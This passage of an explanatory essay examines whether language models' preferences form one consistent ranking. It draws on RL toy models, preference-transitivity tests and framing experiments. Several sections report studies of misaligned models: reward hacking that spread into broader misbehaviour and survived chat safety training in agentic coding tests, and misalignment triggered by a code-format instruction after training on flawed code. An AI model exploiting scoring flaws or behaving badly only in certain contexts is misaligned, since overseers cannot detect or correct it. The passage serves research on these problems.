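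Nobody has yet checked these mathematical results against a trained model. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the one that practice at local skill never helps reward-seeking attempts. A reader raised the more basic difficulty that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks, but using it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general abilities without favouring a general desire for reward.

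### When motivations earn the same reward

If two motivations earn the same reward, their shares at the start of training can decide which one prevails. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by an AI safety research group, gives a simple proof. The policy chooses among a few strategies, each with an adjustable score, and a strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Training raises each score at a rate equal to the strategy's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average, J. For two strategies a and b that both earn the highest reward, r*, this gives

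rate of change of ln(π_a / π_b) = (π_a − π_b)(r* − J)

As long as some attempts still use a worse strategy, r* is greater than J. The more common of the two strategies therefore keeps increasing its lead over the other, because the policy tries it, and so reinforces it, more often.

This can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose an assistant starts by using strategy a in 6% of its attempts and strategy b in 4%. Both earn a reward of 1, and the other 90% of attempts earn 0. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, about 91% of all attempts use strategy a and about 8% use strategy b. A KL penalty works against this by preserving the reference policy's proportions.

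Geodesic applies the result to motivations that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In its simulation, an aligned motivation and a misaligned one led to success on the training task equally often, but only the aligned one worked well in new situations. Three runs that began with different shares of the two motivations had indistinguishable success rates in training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motivation generalized well. Geodesic stresses that such simulations do not prove that language models behave this way. The simulation also has only one task, so it does not test whether variety in training favours a general motivation.

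### Good behaviour that stayed in chat

A 2025 experiment from the AI company Anthropic suggests that a language model's motivations can remain tied to particular contexts (MacDiarmid and colleagues, summarized in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). During reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks and began to misbehave more broadly. Further safety training, based on human feedback and chat-like prompts, removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents, which included realistic coding sessions.

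This is evidence against the idea that training always produces one general motivation. It also fits Ren's account of shared parameters, in which an update on one prompt has little effect on others that the network processes differently. But a model that acts as an agent has different options from one that only answers questions, which could partly explain why the two behave differently.

Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments come closer to changing only the frame. They trained the language model GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it general questions unrelated to code. Even when flawed code made up 90% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With that instruction, the rate was still 22.3%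 when only 20% of the training data was flawed code.

The questions were the same in both conditions, so the format changed the model's behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a network can fit harmful training data either by changing its general tendencies or by learning a tendency tied to a context. Ordinary conversations in the training mixture counteract a general change, but not a tendency to behave badly when the prompt looks like code.

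This may also explain the contrast with the maze agents. When an agent was rewarded for reaching red crosses, its training usually did not discourage it from pursuing other crosses, so its preference could spread. Training GPT-4o on mixed data encouraged it to keep two kinds of behaviour separate, and it could use the coding format to do so. The comparison is only suggestive, because Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on example answers rather than with reinforcement learning.

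The order of training also mattered. When Dubiński and colleagues trained the model on flawed code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding format fell to 0.41%. That was about ten times the rate without the format, but far below the rate after mixed training.

A developer may not know which feature of a prompt separates the two kinds of behaviour. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction during training to stop an unwanted behaviour from spreading. The behaviour usually disappeared in tests without any instruction. It returned when the test prompt contained the training instruction, and sometimes when it contained one with the opposite meaning.

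## What tests of language models show

The training objective and the way networks generalize don't settle whether a language model's choices will fit one ranking of outcomes, so researchers have tested models directly. They usually offer a model two options at a time, thousands of times. The models rarely choose in cycles, but many of their choices change with the task, the wording or the other options offered.

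### Evidence for a single ranking

The main evidence for consistency comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each option.

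They then drew sets of three outcomes at random and looked for cycles. A model that answered by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also gave more decisive answers.

To turn the choices into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. This gives

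P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The means put all the outcomes in one ranking, and the formula fitted the choices of larger models better.

The design makes some inconsistencies hard to see. Many of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in importance, and cycles are less likely when few comparisons are close. Combining the two orders also hides any effect of order. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all outcomes, just as the assistant that recommends the city mentioned first appears indifferent between Amsterdam and Bangkok.

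### Changing the writing task

The utilities stayed stable under several changes to the prompt, including translation into seven languages, new option labels and unrelated text placed before the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that none of these changes affects what the model is asked to do. They therefore put the same questions inside four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script) and compared the answers with those to a neutral prompt. Five models made over 1.2 million choices and could reason briefly before each one.

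In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked language models which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes", more beautiful people or a higher life expectancy. They used 15 countries and six such questions. For each model and question, they tested whether two contexts led to different choices, and found a significant difference in 37% of 300 comparisons. They also tested smaller changes on one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording the prompt made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of sampling did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold.

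The other experiment fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted, animals saved and nuclear war. The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. Even so, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts, and 21.9% of these comparisons showed a significant change. The average shift was 2.5 places out of 50.

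The strength of preference varied more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate between the two. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Sampling error accounts for some of that gap, because the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if the true rate were the same in every context. For a tenth of the pairs, the highest rate was more than 22 times the lowest, probably in part because small errors change a ratio greatly when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

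These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank a cure for Alzheimer's above a small debt in every context and still rank closer pairs differently from one context to another. In the school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions in which the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

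Such shifts are inconsistencies only if the writing task merely frames the question and adds no relevant information. Someone writing a Reddit post may want a different answer from someone writing a school essay, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The factual questions are easier to interpret, because a country's life expectancy is the same in a news article and a video script. On the questions about life expectancy and democracy, 31% of comparisons still differed significantly. These differences were unevenly spread across models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounting for 14 of the 31.

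### Strong stochastic transitivity

A model's choice frequencies can conflict with a simple account of its preferences even when its most frequent choices contain no cycle. Suppose it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If one score per option determines the choices, apart from random noise of the same kind for every option, the gap between A and C must be at least as large as either of the smaller gaps. The model should therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. In symbols, if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, then

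P(A, C) ≥ max( P(A, B), P(B, C) )

If the model chose A over C only 60% of the time, it would violate the condition, although the ranking A, B, C would still match its most frequent choices.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

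Some violations occur by chance when frequencies come from a limited number of answers. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They gave each item a score equal to its average rate of being chosen.
2. They fitted a curve that predicts the choice between two items from the difference in their scores. The curve could have any shape, provided that a larger difference never made the higher-scoring item less likely to win.
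3. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared the violations with those in the real answers.

In nearly all combinations of model and task, the real answers violated the condition significantly more than the simulated ones. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

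When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order, the excess remained for every model and task. Averaged over sets of three items, the typical excess shortfall in probability ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which would be hard to notice in use, to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the sacrifice dilemmas.

The control for order also has a weakness. It fixes which item in each pair comes first, so a model that favours the first option gives some items a constant advantage over others. Suppose an assistant's scores are 0 for Amsterdam, 0.7 for Bangkok and 1.4 for Cardiff, and the first city mentioned gets a bonus of 1 in log-odds. If the prompts always list the cities alphabetically, the assistant chooses Amsterdam over Bangkok 57% of the time, Bangkok over Cardiff 57%, and Cardiff over Amsterdam 60%. These preferences form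 a cycle even though the assistant has only one ranking. Averaging over both orders removes the cycle. The main test does this, but it also mixes the four wordings, so a model that both favours the first option and changes its ranking with the wording could fail both tests without having several rankings for any one wording. Averaging over orders within each wording would remove both effects.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. Their test supports this only if the noise is the same for every item, but the model of Mazeika and colleagues lets the noise differ between items. Suppose A has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. The formula gives P(A, B) = 0.63, P(B, C) = 0.92 and P(A, C) = 0.74. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity because P(A, C) is less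 than P(B, C), yet the means rank A above B and B above C. Only a cycle in the true choice probabilities would rule out an account of this kind. The athlete, the executive and the old woman appear to form such a cycle.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent orderings, a "parliament of thoughts". They note that language models learn from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and then from annotators who may disagree. If each answer draws on one of several orderings, the most frequent answers can form a cycle, just as majority votes can among annotators who are each consistent.

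Chawla and colleagues' statistical model generates each choice by first drawing one of up to five orderings, with fixed probabilities. With some probability it then picks between the two items at random, to allow for cases where the language model does not favor either item. Otherwise it uses the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's scores. To test whether the extra orderings improved predictions, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choice in each held-out pair. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the sacrifice dilemmas and little or none on jokes and city populations.

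The number of orderings varied by model and task. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the dilemmas, and it mostly favored protecting children and pregnant women, but describing its choices about jokes took about three. On city populations, one of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others put it third. Because populations are facts, Chawla and colleagues interpret these orderings as persistent confusion about particular cities rather than competing values.

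In some cases, a mixture of orderings does not explain the violations. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the mixture used only one ordering, although the test for violations had found a typical excess of 7.7 percentage points. The mixture for Gemma 3 12B also used only one ordering on three tasks where the model had significant violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could resemble a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

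Researchers could also tell some cyclic policies from a mixture of rankings by measuring P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A). As explained in the cycle example, this sum cannot exceed 2 for a mixture, but it would be near 3 for a policy that had fully learned a cyclic reward. The test could miss a weakly cyclic policy, whose sum might stay below 2.

### Portfolios and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between financial portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk, and the model answered with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster could read the score behind each answer directly for seven models, and they estimated choice probabilities for the other five by asking repeatedly.

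The test of transitivity used sets of three portfolios where the model had chosen A over B and B over C, or the reverse of both. A model choosing at random between A and C would agree with those earlier choices half the time. The twelve models did so between 85.7% and 100% of the time, and four never produced a cycle. Every model also gave the higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than its alternative.

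The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster tested whether irrelevant labels affected their choices. Most of the models strongly favoured one label even when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove this bias from the transitivity scores, so those scores describe the models' corrected rankings, not their behaviour in a single prompt.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 1 meant that the odds stayed the same, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. These correspond to changes in the odds by factors of about 15 and 1.2, respectively. A change in the odds can reverse the choice when a model is nearly indifferent between the original two, but even a large change may leave a strong favourite as the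 most likely choice.

### One vote described in two ways

The largest framing effect comes from a voting game. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of nearly the same rules, 20 times each. In one description, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the other, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The descriptions differ in how they treat an exact tie, which is very unlikely in a large vote.

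The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first description and 68.8% with the second. All three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The DeepSeek models chose B in 25% and 35% of trials, a difference that was not significant.

Reasoning may reduce the effect. Among answers without a visible reasoning trace, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% under one description to 81.1% under the other. Among answers with a trace, it rose from 0.3% to 25.4%. However, Wang and Zhang describe this comparison as exploratory, and differences between the models in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

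The models may have switched because they expected a different vote, so the switch does not prove that they ranked the outcomes differently. Choosing A guarantees the voter's own survival under both descriptions. Choosing B can save others but is dangerous unless enough people do the same, so a voter who cares about others has to predict the vote. A voter who reads in the second description that everyone can survive, and assumes that all the others read the same words, might reasonably expect more of them to choose B. It could then change its choice without changing its ranking of the outcomes. Asking the models to predict the vote, or telling them the expected result, would separate the two explanations.

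### Does next-word prediction make cycles inevitable?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the reward. The models had learned from different text, and their developers had trained them further in different ways. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that context-dependence comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, because it appeared in models from three countries and with two kinds of architecture. But all five models had gone through later training too, so the comparison cannot show which stage was responsible.

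Goldstein also gives a philosophical argument that prediction causes inconsistent preferences. He argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that chooses by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences. Suppose a model's predictions reflect the following probabilities for how a speaker ranks the three cities.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 0.4 |
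| Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam | 0.2 |
| Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok | 0.2 |
| Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | 0.2 |

Adding up the rankings that favour each answer gives Amsterdam a 0.6 chance against Bangkok, Bangkok 0.6 against Cardiff, and Cardiff 0.6 against Amsterdam. A model that always gives the more likely answer therefore chooses in a cycle. Every ranking in the table is consistent, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate, but the most likely answers to separate questions need not all fit a single consistent set of preferences.

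The example proves that cycles are possible, but not that they must occur. If one ranking has a probability above 0.5, a model that always gives the likelier answer reproduces that ranking and so avoids cycles. Goldstein adds that a model that samples its answers can produce a cycle whenever it gives some probability to two different rankings, but this is false if the two rankings differ only in the order of Amsterdam and Bangkok and both put Cardiff last. The model may then recommend either Amsterdam or Bangkok when offered both, but it always recommends each of them over Cardiff, so no cycle can arise.

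Goldstein says that training on human feedback is irrelevant to the argument, because the model still produces probabilities for words and chooses its output from them. But the argument also depends on those probabilities being spread over several rankings. Goldstein defends this assumption by saying that a good predictor of varied text should rarely be certain, and that training penalizes extreme predictions. Goldstein concedes that a model could avoid the problem if it were certain of its answers to questions about preferences.

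If reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty and a reward based on a single utility function with no ties, the optimal policy always follows one ranking on the training prompts, whatever text the model first learned from. The policy still outputs a probability for each word, but those probabilities no longer predict what a human writer would say.

A KL penalty, however, can preserve a cycle already in the reference policy. Suppose the model in the table is the reference policy, the penalty weight β is 0.1, and the rewards rank Amsterdam first, Bangkok second and Cardiff third. The cycle survives if Amsterdam's reward is 0.02 higher than Cardiff's, but not if it is 0.2 higher.

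Goldstein's argument therefore explains how preference cycles might arise, but it doesn't prove that a model trained by reinforcement learning must have them. It applies best to choices that training never rewarded or rewarded only weakly. Goldstein also allows that a model can stay consistent within one conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the prompt. Most of the tests described here presented each question separately, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

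### How to isolate the effect of the reward

A controlled experiment would train copies of one starting model with different rewards and keep everything else the same. Buchanan and Foster have done something close to one half of this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios according to the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β, here, measures aversion to risk. One copy had a target β of 0.0001 and another a target of 0.0045. On portfolio choices outside the training set, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456, so the preference carried over to new menus. The share of rankings completed without a cycle was 99.4% in the original model, 100% in the first copy and 95.8% in the second. Training on a single utility function did not guarantee perfect consistency.

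However, Buchanan and Foster trained the model on target odds instead of rewarding its choices, and they added penalties for cycles and for sensitivity to order. They also did not train a copy on a utility function that changed with the prompt.

A fuller experiment could use 21 holiday destinations that the starting model likes about equally. The researchers would train on 168 of the 210 possible pairs and test on the other 42. In training, the right answer to each prompt would earn a reward of 1 and the wrong answer 0. Three groups of copies of the model would differ only in which answer is right.

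| Reward | Right answer | Best score for one fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The destination that is higher in a fixed ranking | 1 |
| Circle | With the destinations in a circle, the one that has the other among the next ten clockwise | About 0.74 |
| Two rankings | The higher destination in a fixed ranking if the prompt opens with a greeting, and the lower one if it does not | 0.5 |

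A policy that learned the rule perfectly would score 1 in every group. The researchers would have to check that every group came close to 1, because a copy that had not finished learning might look more or less consistent than its reward requires. They would also repeat the training with the destinations shuffled, so that preferences left over from pretraining did not favour one rule. They would train other copies with random rewards to measure how much the training process changes choices by itself.

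The tests would use the 42 unseen pairs, new wordings, and writing tasks like those of Trhlik and colleagues. Even a policy that followed the circle perfectly would choose in a cycle on only 385 of the 1,330 sets of three destinations, or 29%. The researchers should compare the measured rate with 29%, not 100%.

If the copies trained on the circle also followed it on unseen pairs, they would have learned a cyclic pattern that generalizes. If their answers to unseen pairs instead fitted a ranking, learning would have added an order that the reward did not require, as it seems to have done in the maze agents. The copies trained on one ranking would test whether preferences depend on context. If their choices varied less between writing tasks than the starting model's, training with a reward that ignores the prompt would have made preferences more stable. If they varied just as much, a consistent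 reward on the training prompts would not be enough to stabilize preferences across writing tasks, and developers would have to include those tasks in training.
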